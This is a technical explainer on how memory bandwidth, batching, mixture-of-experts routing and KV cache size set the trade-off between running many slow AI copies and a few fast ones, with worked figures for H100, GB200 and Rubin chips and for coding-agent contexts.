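# Many slow AI copies or a few fast ones: how memory bandwidth and batching set the trade-off

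## What happens inside the hardware when an AI copy runs?

According to a common argument about AI risk, systems no more capable than people could still overpower humanity, because a developer could run a great many of them at once and each could think faster than a person. How many copies a developer can run, and how fast, depends partly on the hardware. A given stock of chips doesn't fix either number, but the copies share the same memory and arithmetic units, so running each copy faster means running fewer of them. The size of this trade-off depends on how a language model produces text.

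### Tokens, weights and the two stages of a request

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, according to a rule of thumb in NVIDIA's talk *LLM Inference Sizing Benchmarking End to End Inference Systems* (2024). The model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, which sit in matrices in a stack of layers. To produce a token, the chip makes one pass through the model, multiplying numbers that represent the text by one matrix after another until the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one of them.

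Every request goes through two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes the input. The whole input is available from the start, so the chip can run thousands of tokens through each matrix together. In decode, the chip produces the output, one token per pass. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the chip cannot compute the 200th token until the software has picked the 199th, unless the 199th is guessed in advance. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as inherently parallel and often limited by arithmetic, and decode as inherently sequential and limited by memory.

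Within each layer, the model compares the newest token with all the earlier ones. For each earlier token it needs two lists of numbers: a key, which determines how much weight that token gets, and a value, which is the information it contributes. Keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the software computes them once and keeps them in the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. Prefill fills the cache, and each decode step reads it and adds one more token's keys and values.

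The software can also keep the cache after a request ends. A coding agent, for example, typically sends its whole history back to the model after every command it runs, adding only the command's result at the end. If the history is still cached, the chip needs to process only the new part. Long-running agents depend on this technique, called prefix reuse.

### What counts as a copy

Here, a "copy" means one stream of generation in progress, with its own context, not a separate set of weights. Two people talking to the same chatbot are using two copies, and so are two agents fixing different bugs, even if one group of chips serves both and holds the weights only once.

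Copies can share the weights because they all use the same ones, which do not change while the model is in use. The chip can fetch a matrix from memory once and multiply it by the current token of every copy it is serving. The number of copies processed together is the batch size. Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha about the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, treats reading the weights as a fixed overhead of each decode step, shared among the copies in the batch.

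The context is different because each copy has its own text and therefore its own keys and values. The chip has to read each copy's cache separately, and each read serves only that copy. (Copies that begin with identical instructions can share the cache for those instructions, but not for the text that follows.) Patel and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the part of the work that uses the cache therefore stays limited by memory, however large the batch becomes.

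### One request on one chip

A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on one H100, a chip NVIDIA announced in 2022. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor holds the weights and the caches. NVIDIA gives its capacity as 80 gigabytes and its bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes the chip can move between memory and its arithmetic units each second.

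Arithmetic speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second. A chip's peak FLOP/s is the speed it could reach if it never had to wait for data. NVIDIA advertises a peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes the chip can skip zeros that fall in a regular pattern in the weights. For ordinary matrices, the peak is half that, 1,979 trillion, according to NVIDIA's datasheet.

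Suppose a request arrives with 4,000 tokens of input, and the answer will be 500 tokens long. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is the counting rule in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. That makes 140 billion operations per token and 560 trillion for the whole input, ignoring the comparisons between tokens, which add only a little at this length. The arithmetic takes 0.28 seconds at peak speed, while reading the 70 gigabytes of weights once takes 0.021 seconds, so arithmetic is the slow part of prefill.

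During decode, by contrast, the chip spends most of its time reading memory. To produce a single token, it reads the same 70 gigabytes, which again takes 21 milliseconds, and does 140 billion operations with them, which take 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore busy for about one three-hundredth of the time. Each token needs another full read, so the 500 tokens of the answer take about ten and a half seconds, although they involve only an eighth of the arithmetic that the input did.

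Decoding with a single copy takes two operations for each byte the chip reads, but an H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

The chip rereads weights it has only just used because they don't fit in the memory on the processor itself. This memory, called SRAM, is much faster than HBM but much smaller. The H100's largest on-chip cache holds 50 megabytes according to NVIDIA (2022), and the weights take up 1,400 times as much. By the time the last layer's weights have passed through, the first layer's are no longer in the cache. Ma and Patterson recount that the chip companies Cerebras and Groq both tried to do without external memory by filling large chips with SRAM, but had to add it once language models outgrew the SRAM.

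Newer chips are faster on both counts. The table repeats the calculation for a Blackwell chip in NVIDIA's GB200 system, using specifications from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, and for the current Rubin chip, using NVIDIA's specifications. The arithmetic figures exclude the shortcut.

| Chip | HBM | Bandwidth | Peak 8-bit arithmetic | Reading 70 GB | Arithmetic for one token | Ratio of the two times |
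| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1,979 trillion/s | 20.9 ms | 0.071 ms | 295 |
| GB200 (one GPU) | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | 5,000 trillion/s | 8.8 ms | 0.028 ms | 313 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 17,500 trillion/s | 3.6 ms | 0.008 ms | 456 |

The highest possible speed of a single copy on one chip follows the bandwidth column, rising from 48 tokens per second to 114 and then to 274. Peak arithmetic grew faster than bandwidth between the H100 and Rubin, so a single copy leaves even more of the newer chip idle. Ma and Patterson report the same trend for NVIDIA's chips from 2012 to 2022, when 64-bit arithmetic performance grew 80-fold and bandwidth grew 17-fold.

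### How real chips compare with the calculation

*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured how busy the processing units in a version of the H100 were while it ran four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Utilization was between 73 and 97 percent during the large matrix multiplications of prefill, and between 6.5 and 12.7 percent during decode with batches of one to eight copies.

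Even that figure overstates how much useful work the chip does during decode. The H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and at these batch sizes only one to eight of the rows contain real tokens. The rest are padding, which the counter includes as work. According to Siavashi and colleagues, the counter overstates useful work by a factor of 8 to 64. For a single copy, that leaves useful utilization well under 1 percent, consistent with the 0.3 percent calculated above.

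Prefix reuse lowered utilization in the same study. With more than 99 percent of a 2,048-token input already in the cache, prefill utilization fell to between 8 and 11 percent for the three dense models and the dense parts of the fourth. Prefill with so few new tokens is much like decode because the chip still has to read the weights but does little computation with them.

The speeds in the table are ceilings, and a single copy can run far below them. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with one copy running. One of the models reached 81 percent of the speed that bandwidth would allow on an L4, a cheap chip with slow memory, but 27 percent on an H100. Part of the difference comes from the delay in launching each of the many small operations in a pass. This delay is the same on both chips, so it takes up a larger share of the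 time on the faster one. Removing most of it sped up the H100 by 26 percent, to about a third of its ceiling. Epoch AI found a similar figure when it fitted a model of inference to 111 benchmark runs. Systems achieved about 30 percent of their rated bandwidth and 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed, although the bandwidth figure also reflects the time that chips spend exchanging data.

### Capacity, bandwidth and arithmetic

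Three separate limits decide what the hardware can do, and it helps to keep them apart.

Memory capacity limits the number of copies, because the memory must hold the weights once plus a cache for every copy. In the H100 example, the weights leave 10 gigabytes free. By Patel and Singh's figures, a copy of a Llama model of this size needs about 1.3 gigabytes of cache for 4,000 tokens of context, so at most seven copies fit.

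Bandwidth is about what the chip can read in time. Each decode step has to bring in the weights and all the caches:

reading time = (bytes of weights + bytes of all caches) ÷ memory bandwidth

Arithmetic is about what the chip can compute in time. The operations grow with the number of copies:

arithmetic time = 2 × weights used per token × batch size ÷ FLOP/s

Loading and computing can overlap, since the chip can load one layer while it computes another. Epoch AI therefore takes the longer of the two times as the duration of a step. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago et al., 2025), a study of theoretical limits from NVIDIA's research arm, does the same and then adds the time chips spend waiting for each other when the model is spread over several chips.

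Seven copies fill the H100's memory. At each step, the chip spends 23.6 milliseconds reading 79 gigabytes and half a millisecond doing arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle about 98 percent of the time.

A change in a model's design can affect its arithmetic, memory capacity and bandwidth needs differently. Most of the largest models are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them per token. It needs less than half the arithmetic per token of the 70-billion-weight model in the example, but memory must hold all trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The bandwidth it needs depends on the batch size. A single copy needs only the experts chosen for its own token, but the copies in a large batch use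 different experts, so the chip has to read nearly all of them.

Even a large batch does not always make full use of the arithmetic units. *SLIM* (2026) reports that with 256 copies of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B in the batch, memory bandwidth use was close to its maximum while the arithmetic units were still well below capacity.

### Speed, numbers and total output

The tokens per second that one copy produces are its serial speed. The tokens per second that all copies on the hardware produce together are the throughput. If the copies run at the same speed,

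serial speed × number of copies = throughput

A chip produces more tokens in total when it runs more copies at once, though each copy runs more slowly. One copy on the H100 in the example could run at 47 tokens per second. Seven copies could each run at 42, for a total of nearly 300. Each copy loses about a tenth of its speed, but the chip produces about six times as many tokens because each reading of the weights serves all seven copies. Adding copies continues to raise the total, if there is enough memory for them, until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens at the critical batch size.

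The range is wider on larger systems. Davies and colleagues calculated limits for Llama 3 70B on eight chips, each with somewhat more bandwidth than an H100, and with about 4,000 tokens of context per copy. A single copy could reach 486 tokens per second. With as many copies as the memory could hold, which works out to around 1,100, each would run at 43 tokens per second, for a total of 48,000. Running one copy instead of 1,100 makes that copy eleven times faster but reduces total output by 99 percent.

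Companies that sell access to models run them near the slow end. In spot checks in spring 2026, Epoch AI found leading models running at about 30 to 60 tokens per second for each user, or roughly 1,350 to 2,700 words a minute.

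## Why is it cheaper to run many copies together, and where does the saving stop?

The saving from sharing each read of the weights ends at the critical batch size. Two figures from a chip's datasheet and the number of bytes per weight are enough to calculate that size.

### Deriving the critical batch size

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from the simplest case: a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, running on a single chip, with texts so short that the KV caches hardly matter. Let N be the number of weights, p the bytes each weight takes up, B the memory bandwidth, C the chip's FLOP/s and b the batch size. Without the caches, the reading time given earlier becomes pN/B and the arithmetic time 2Nb/C. The longer of the two again sets the pace:

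time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Each pass produces b tokens, one per copy. The chip time that a token costs is therefore the length of the pass divided by b:

chip-seconds per token = max(pN/(bB), 2N/C)

The first term shrinks as the batch grows, because more copies split the cost of the reading. The second term does not contain b at all, since every token needs its own 2N operations however many other copies are running. The cost per token falls until the two terms are equal and then stays where it is. Setting pN/B equal to 2Nb/C and solving for b gives the critical batch size:

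b* = pC/2B

A small dense model and a large one reach the critical batch size at the same number of copies, because extra weights increase the time spent reading them and the time spent computing by the same factor.

On an H100 with 8-bit weights, p is 1, C is 1,979 trillion and B is 3.35 trillion, so b* is 295. With 16-bit weights, p doubles and the arithmetic speed halves, to 989 trillion according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, so b* is still 295. For the current Rubin chip, NVIDIA's specifications give 456 with either 8-bit or 4-bit weights, and 208 with 16-bit weights, because the chip's arithmetic is comparatively slow for those. The 295 and 456 match the ratios in the earlier table of chips, because if the arithmetic for one token takes 1/295 of the reading time, the arithmetic for 295 tokens takes as long as the reading.

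In an April 2026 blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, puts the figure at around 300 for most GPUs and says it is fairly stable between generations. Rubin's figure is about 50 percent higher at the precisions that matter most for running models, so it needs a larger batch than its predecessors to reach its lowest cost.

Real chips reach neither their rated bandwidth nor their rated arithmetic speed, and b* shifts depending on which falls further short. Erdil assumes 75 percent of the bandwidth and 70 percent of the arithmetic speed, which lowers the H100's figure slightly, to 276. Epoch AI's figures, about 30 percent of the bandwidth and 65 percent of the arithmetic speed, would raise it to as much as 640. Pope advises doubling or tripling the calculated batch size. The datasheet figure is therefore probably low, but it gives the right order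 of magnitude.

### Speed and cost at four batch sizes

The table shows the formulas' results for the 70-billion-weight model on an H100, again ignoring the caches. The last column is based on a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the price Erdil uses.

| Batch size | Time per pass | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Throughput (tokens/s) | Chip-seconds per million tokens | Cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
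| 1 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 48 | 20,900 | $11.60 |
| 30 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 1,440 | 700 | $0.39 |
| 300 | 21.2 ms | 47 | 14,100 | 71 | $0.04 |
| 3,000 | 212 ms | 4.7 | 14,100 | 71 | $0.04 |

Below the critical batch size, extra copies add almost nothing to the total cost. Going from one copy to 30 leaves each copy's speed unchanged and divides the cost per token by 30, because the arithmetic units were idle almost all the time with one copy. At 300 copies, the batch is just past the critical size, so the cost per token has reached its minimum, and each copy still runs at nearly full speed.

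Beyond that point the chip has no spare arithmetic capacity. With 3,000 copies in the batch, each one runs at a tenth of the speed and the total output does not change. An operator with 3,000 requests and ten chips should therefore put 300 requests on each chip. That uses the same chip time per token as running all 3,000 on one chip, and every user gets an answer ten times sooner. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, asked about a "slow mode", in which customers accept long waits for a lower price. Pope's curves show that it would save little, because once a batch is large enough, the remaining cost comes from work that each copy needs for itself.

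In this simple case, there is hardly any trade-off between the number of copies and their speed. Removing 299 of the 300 copies would speed up the last one by less than 2 percent, and hardware that can run one copy at full speed has nearly enough bandwidth and arithmetic capacity to run 300 at that speed. This favours the view that AI systems could be numerous, but not the idea that an operator could turn many slow copies into a few very fast ones on the same chip. In practice, operators can make that exchange only because of the copies' caches, the option of spreading a model over more chips, and mixture-of-experts designs, all of which the simple case leaves out.

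### The roofline picture

Engineers usually present these limits as a graph, the roofline model. The horizontal axis shows arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves from memory. The vertical axis shows how many operations per second the chip can achieve. Patel and Singh write the limit as

achievable FLOP/s = min(C, B × arithmetic intensity)

At low intensity, on the left of the graph, the line slopes upwards because memory delivers B bytes per second and the chip can do only as many operations as those bytes allow. The line turns flat when it reaches C, the peak arithmetic speed. This happens at an intensity of C/B, which is 591 operations per byte for an H100 with 8-bit numbers.

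Decode with b copies does 2b operations for every weight of p bytes, so its intensity is 2b/p operations per byte. With 8-bit weights, going from one copy to 30 raises the intensity from 2 to 60, and the usable share of the chip's peak from 0.3 to 10 percent. The corner of the roofline is at 295 copies, which is b* again. A prefill of 4,000 tokens has an intensity of about 8,000 even with a single request, far past the corner. Batching therefore saves a great deal in decode and very little in a long prefill.

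The parts of a single pass can differ widely in intensity, the amount of arithmetic done per byte read from memory. As the batch grows, intensity rises for the matrices that every copy uses. It also rises for the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, but much more slowly. The comparisons with earlier tokens remain limited by memory bandwidth because each copy reads its own cache.

### Why sparse models need larger batches

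DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025) describes how the model chooses which weights to use. In 58 of its 61 layers, a small matrix called the router scores 256 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The choice is made separately for every token and every layer, so a second copy usually adds nearly as much reading of weights from memory as the first.

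Erdil works out the expected reading from the chance that an expert goes unused. Let s be the total number of experts divided by the number active for each token, which is 256/8 = 32 here. If the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, the chance that one copy skips a given expert is 1 − 1/s. The chance that all b copies skip it is (1 − 1/s)^b. The chip therefore reads, on average,

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

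The next table shows this calculation for DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per weight. About 16.5 billion of its weights are used for every token, so the hardware reads them in every pass, whatever the batch size. The last column gives the maximum speed of each copy if reading weights were the only limit, relative to a copy running alone.

| Copies in the batch | Share of experts read | Weights read per pass | Weights read per token produced | Speed of each copy (one copy = 100) |
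| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 37 GB | 37 GB | 100 |
| 16 | 40% | 277 GB | 17 GB | 13 |
| 64 | 87% | 585 GB | 9.1 GB | 6.3 |
| 300 | 100% | 671 GB | 2.2 GB | 5.5 |
| 5,400 | 100% | 671 GB | 0.12 GB | 5.5 |

With a dense model, going from one copy to 16 would cut the reading per token to a sixteenth. Here it only falls by about half. Batching pays off properly once the copies are reading nearly all the experts anyway, from roughly 100 copies onwards. From there, additional copies are almost free, as they are for a dense model, but the saving continues for much longer. The hardware reads all 671 billion weights in each pass and does arithmetic with only 37 billion per copy, so the critical batch size is larger by the ratio of the two:

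b* = (pC/2B) × (total weights ÷ weights used per token)

On H100s this comes to 295 × 18, or about 5,400 copies. (The model is too large for one H100, but adding chips increases bandwidth and arithmetic speed equally, so the formula also holds for a group of them.) Pope's version of the rule is 300 times the sparsity. The lecture applies it to DeepSeek with a sparsity of 8 and gets over 2,000 copies, but that assumes 32 of 256 experts are active, and the model activates eight. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the threshold at about 1,600 for Qwen3, a less sparse model that uses 8 of 128 experts. The paper also uses a lower estimate of how much arithmetic a chip can do per byte.

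The threshold can also be expressed in tokens per expert. An average expert receives b/s tokens, so a batch of 32 in a model like DeepSeek's provides only one token per expert (*FORGE*, 2026). In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) calculate that an expert in a large Qwen3 model needs 1,418 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit on a GB200, and that services built for quick responses supply only a few hundred. But their formula counts a full byte for each 4-bit number. Counting half a byte instead lowers the threshold to about 430, so such services may be fairly close to it.

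Measurements roughly support the formula. *SlimWise* (Park, Jeun et al., 2026) tested a 35-billion-weight Qwen model that uses 8 of 256 experts, the same proportion as DeepSeek-V3. A batch of 64 read about 75 percent of the expert weights, where the formula predicts 87 percent. Real routers favour some experts over others, so copies overlap more than they would by chance. This overlap only means that it takes a larger batch to read nearly all the experts. The largest batch tested did so, and each expert still processed fewer than ten tokens on average. *Sieve* (2026) reports that at a batch size of 64, between 20 and 44 percent of expert computations in three recent models served a single token.

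Park and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of reading weights from memory from that of arithmetic. They blocked some of the model's experts but kept the number of experts per token at eight, which reduces the reading and leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Decode throughput rose by up to about 50 percent, while prefill throughput changed by no more than a few percent. Oncescu and colleagues reduced the reading in a different way. With 16 copies in the batch, they sent tokens to experts that the chip was already loading for other copies. This cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39 percent in one model and 15 percent in a larger one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

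Mixture-of-experts models also bring back a trade-off between the number of copies and their speed. A single copy of DeepSeek-V3 running alone reads one-eighteenth as much per pass as a large batch does, so it could in principle run 18 times faster. Nearly all of that gain comes at very small batch sizes. Cutting the batch from 5,400 copies to 300 removes 94 percent of the copies without speeding up the rest. Cutting it from 300 to 16 makes each copy 2.4 times faster, and the rest of the gain comes from going from 16 copies to one. Communication delays between chips take away part of the gain.

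### Keeping the batch full

Filling a batch of thousands takes a lot of traffic. At 20 milliseconds per pass, 5,400 copies produce 270,000 tokens per second. Pope told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a batch of about 2,000 would need roughly a thousandth of the worldwide traffic Google had announced for its Gemini models. A large provider can fill many such batches at once, but a company that runs the same model privately for a few dozen employees cannot, so it pays far more per token for the same hardware. Mazurek and Schreiber point out that the fixed cost of loading the model is the same for everyone, but sparse models need many more users to share it. A developer can also fill a batch by running more agents for its own research, provided it has enough useful work for them.

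Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths, so it is hard to keep a batch full even when demand is high. Suppose the software collects four requests that need 100, 200, 300 and 1,400 tokens, and starts no others until all four have finished. The hardware makes 1,400 passes, which could have produced 5,600 tokens, but it produces only 2,000.

Modern serving software avoids this with continuous batching, which Park and colleagues trace to work by Yu and colleagues in 2022. Between passes, the software removes any copy that has produced its last token and gives its place to a waiting request. Pope compares the system to a train that departs every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full. A request that just misses one departure waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next and gets its token 20 milliseconds after that, so no request has to wait for a batch to fill.

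A new request has to go through prefill before it can join the batch, and a long prefill can delay the next token of every other copy on the same chips. Operators can avoid this delay by running prefill on separate machines and sending the KV cache to the machines that handle decode.

Continuous batching fills empty places in a batch only if requests are waiting. When demand is too low to reach the batch size b*, Erdil advises getting as close to it as possible. On an H100, a batch of thirty requests costs about ten times the minimum per token, and a single copy running alone costs about 295 times the minimum.

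For a sparse model, the formulas give the same penalty of 295 for a single copy, since a copy on its own reads only the weights it uses. In practice the penalty is likely to be higher, because operators usually place different experts on different chips. If 64 chips hold four experts each, the eight experts for one token sit on at most eight chips, so at least 56 chips have no expert to read in that layer. Pope estimates that serving users without batching can be a thousand times more expensive.

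### When contexts are long

These calculations ignore the memory that the copies' contexts take up, which is reasonable only for short texts. The H100 in the example has room for only seven copies with 4,000 tokens of context each. Fitting 300 copies into that space would leave each with about 100 tokens, or a short paragraph. Newer chips have more memory, but their arithmetic speed has grown faster. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) found in *FengHuang* that arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold between NVIDIA's V100 and its GB200.

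Agents work with much more text than in the short-text case. NVIDIA assumes between 32,000 and 400,000 cached tokens per request in its projections for agent services on Rubin systems. Each request's cache has to be read separately, even in a batch, so the cost per token for such an agent can stop falling long before the batch reaches the critical size.

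## How much memory does a long-running agent take up?

Each token in a copy's context adds the same amount to its KV cache. The size of the cache therefore depends on three features of the model and on the length of the text:

cache size = numbers stored per token in each layer × layers × bytes per number × tokens of context

### Keys and values in different models

Models differ most in the first factor because it depends on the design of their attention, the step in which a layer compares the newest token with the earlier ones. Each layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, using units called heads. In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own key and value for each token, usually of 128 numbers each. A layer with 32 heads then stores 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers per token. LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 of these layers. At two bytes per number,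 each token takes up 524,288 bytes, or 512 kibibytes, which is the figure given in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026).

Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads share a key and a value. Mistral 7B has as many layers and heads as LLaMA 7B, but every four heads share a key and a value, so each token takes up a quarter as much memory.

For each token, multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed, stores a compressed list of 512 numbers per layer, from which the model can recover the keys and values of all its heads, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that a layer of DeepSeek-V3 needs 1,152 bytes per token. Full multi-head attention would need 65,536 bytes, 57 times as much.

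The table's figures come from the formula at two bytes per number. They match those in Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, in *KV-LTM* (2026), and in DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The last column assumes 142,000 tokens of context, which is typical for a coding agent but more than the older models can handle.

| Model | Attention | Numbers per token in each layer | Layers | Cache per token | Cache for 142,000 tokens |
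| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | Multi-head | 8,192 | 32 | 524 KB | 74 GB |
| Mistral 7B | Grouped-query | 2,048 | 32 | 131 KB | 19 GB |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped-query | 1,024 | 28 | 57 KB | 8 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | Grouped-query | 2,048 | 80 | 328 KB | 47 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB | 73 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Multi-head latent | 576 | 61 | 70 KB | 10 GB |

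The number of weights is a poor guide to the size of the cache. DeepSeek-V3 has almost a hundred times as many weights as LLaMA 7B but needs less than a seventh of the cache. With full multi-head attention, a single DeepSeek-V3 agent at this length would need 568 GB, which exceeds the combined memory of three GB200 chips. Latent attention shrinks the cache, but Epoch AI estimates that it roughly quadruples the arithmetic that attention needs during decode.

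### Why larger batches stop helping

Let W be the bytes of weights, K the bytes of one copy's cache, b the batch size and B the memory bandwidth. The chip reads the weights once per step and every copy's cache separately, so as long as reading takes longer than arithmetic,

time per token = (W + bK) ÷ B

throughput = bB ÷ (W + bK)

With only a few copies, the chip mostly reads weights, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the throughput. As the batch grows, the caches make up more of the reading, and the throughput approaches a ceiling of B/K. It reaches half that ceiling when b equals W/K, because the chip then spends as long reading the caches as the weights.

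With long contexts, even a small batch can spend more time reading caches than weights. Singh calculates that for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights and caches, this happens in a batch of 32 once each copy has more than 13,400 tokens of context. In a batch of 256, the threshold is 1,700 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the model does at most 11.3 operations per byte read, however large the batch. An H100 needs 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy with 16-bit numbers, so this model has no critical batch size at that context length.

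Measurements on real hardware closely match the theory. *SLIM* measured the attention step of Mistral 7B on a version of the H100. With four copies of about 500 tokens each, attention used 28 percent of the memory bandwidth, and with 258 such copies it used 92 percent. Four copies with inputs of 16,384 tokens each used 87 percent, because the load depends on the total number of tokens in all the caches. In every test, attention did between 3.8 and 4 operations per byte. Singh's formula predicts 4 for this model because four heads share each stored key and value. Attention never reached 1 percent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed.

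*SLIM* also found that throughput levels off well before the memory is full. For some of the smaller models in the study, an operator could have left up to 55 GB of the chip's memory free with little loss of output. Adding copies beyond that point slowed the others and barely increased total output.

### What coding agents need

The most detailed public data on agents comes from programming. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in August. It replays 393 recorded agent sessions with their original timing and pattern of repeated text. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 tokens of output. According to vLLM, an open-source project for serving models, the median session has 43 turns, and prefix reuse can cover more than 96 percent of the input.

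In 44 percent of the sessions, the agent started subagents, which generate separately and have their own contexts. The median among those sessions was four subagents, and a typical subagent ran for a little over two minutes. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* points out that several subagents often start at once, so demand for cache memory comes in bursts. A rack with enough memory for an operator's average load may still run out when many agents start subagents at the same time.

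All 393 sessions came from SemiAnalysis' own staff, most of them heavy users of AI, and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code adds more of its own instructions to the context than some rival programs do. A different product or a lighter user could therefore produce contexts much shorter than the medians. The input lengths are also partly estimates, because the model's reasoning was encrypted and its tokenizer is secret.

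Other data suggests that these lengths are not unique to one firm. In *TraceLab* (2026), Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median step had 119,000 cached tokens and 214 tokens of output, and caches supplied 95.7 percent of all input. However, sessions were shorter, with a median of 15 steps that followed a tool call. *TokTier* (2026) reports a similar reuse rate, 94.1 percent, for six users over ten months.

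Agents that do other work can need less memory. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, analysed more than 121 million calls to models in Microsoft's office products. In the company's research agent, the median context grew from about 10,000 tokens on the first call to 68,000 on the thirtieth, and 80 percent of the input came from caches. The share was 50 percent for Microsoft's coding agent, though its logs counted tokens differently. High reuse depends on the task and on the operator's software, which has to keep the cache until the next call and send that call to the machines that hold it. When a research session moved to another deployment of the same model in the same region, average reuse fell from 89 to 29 percent.

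### How many agents fit on a rack

Kimi K2.6 uses latent attention, and Epoch AI puts its cache at 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, with each number stored in one byte. That is 35 KB per token, or 4.97 GB for an agent with 142,000 tokens of context. A GB200 rack connects 72 chips, which together have 13.4 TB of memory and 576 TB/s of bandwidth. The model's weights take up 0.5 TB, which leaves room for about 2,600 such agents.

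When the memory is full, each step reads all of it. That takes 13.4 ÷ 576 seconds, or 23 milliseconds, so each agent can produce at most 43 tokens per second. Together, the agents produce about 112,000 tokens per second, close to the B/K ceiling of 116,000. The table shows what happens with fewer agents. It assumes that every step reads all the weights, because a hundred or more copies use nearly all of the model's experts between them.

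| Agents | Reading weights | Reading caches | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Throughput (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.9 ms | 0.9 ms | 578 | 58,000 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.9 ms | 4.3 ms | 193 | 96,000 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 ms | 8.6 ms | 105 | 105,000 | 91% |
| 2,600 | 0.9 ms | 22.4 ms | 43 | 112,000 | 96% |

Even with the extra work latent attention adds, the arithmetic for 2,600 agents would take roughly 9 milliseconds per step at peak speed, so reading from memory remains the slower part.

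In the short-text example, removing 299 of 300 copies made the last one less than 2 percent faster. With long contexts, running fewer agents speeds up each one much more, and the first cuts reduce total output only slightly. Going from 2,600 agents to 1,000 more than doubles the speed of those that remain and lowers the rack's output by 6 percent. Going from 2,600 to 100 makes each agent 13 times faster in theory, but the rack loses about half of its output.

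The speed on a full rack does not depend on the model or the length of the context. If every copy is generating and attention reads the whole cache,

serial speed with full memory ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ memory capacity

A longer context reduces the number of copies that fit but doesn't change the speed of each one. The rule gives 42 tokens per second for an H100 and 43 for a GB200. A rack of GB300 chips has 20.7 TB of memory but no more bandwidth than a GB200 rack, so it can hold about 4,100 of these agents but runs each at only 28 tokens per second. The extra memory raises the number of agents by more than half but barely changes their combined output.

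These figures are upper limits. At the 30 percent of rated bandwidth that Epoch AI found in practice, each agent on a full GB200 rack would produce about 13 tokens per second, before any gain from having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. The count of 2,600 agents is also somewhat high, because it uses the median context, while a rack's capacity depends on the average, which is longer. SemiAnalysis' full collection averages about 180,000 tokens per request (610 billion tokens over 3.4 million requests), and around 2,050 agents would fit at that length.

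Measured systems serve fewer agents per chip than the memory calculation gives. vLLM looked for the set-ups with the highest throughput on AgentX that kept the speed per user above 50 tokens per second. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, served 256 sessions at once on 12 GB300 chips, or 21 per chip. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, served 48 sessions on 16 chips, or three per chip. The calculation for Kimi K2.6 gives 36 agents per chip, but at a lower speed and with no chips set aside for prefill. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that memory arithmetic alone can overstate the number of agents per chip by several times, especially for the largest models.

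### Agents that are waiting

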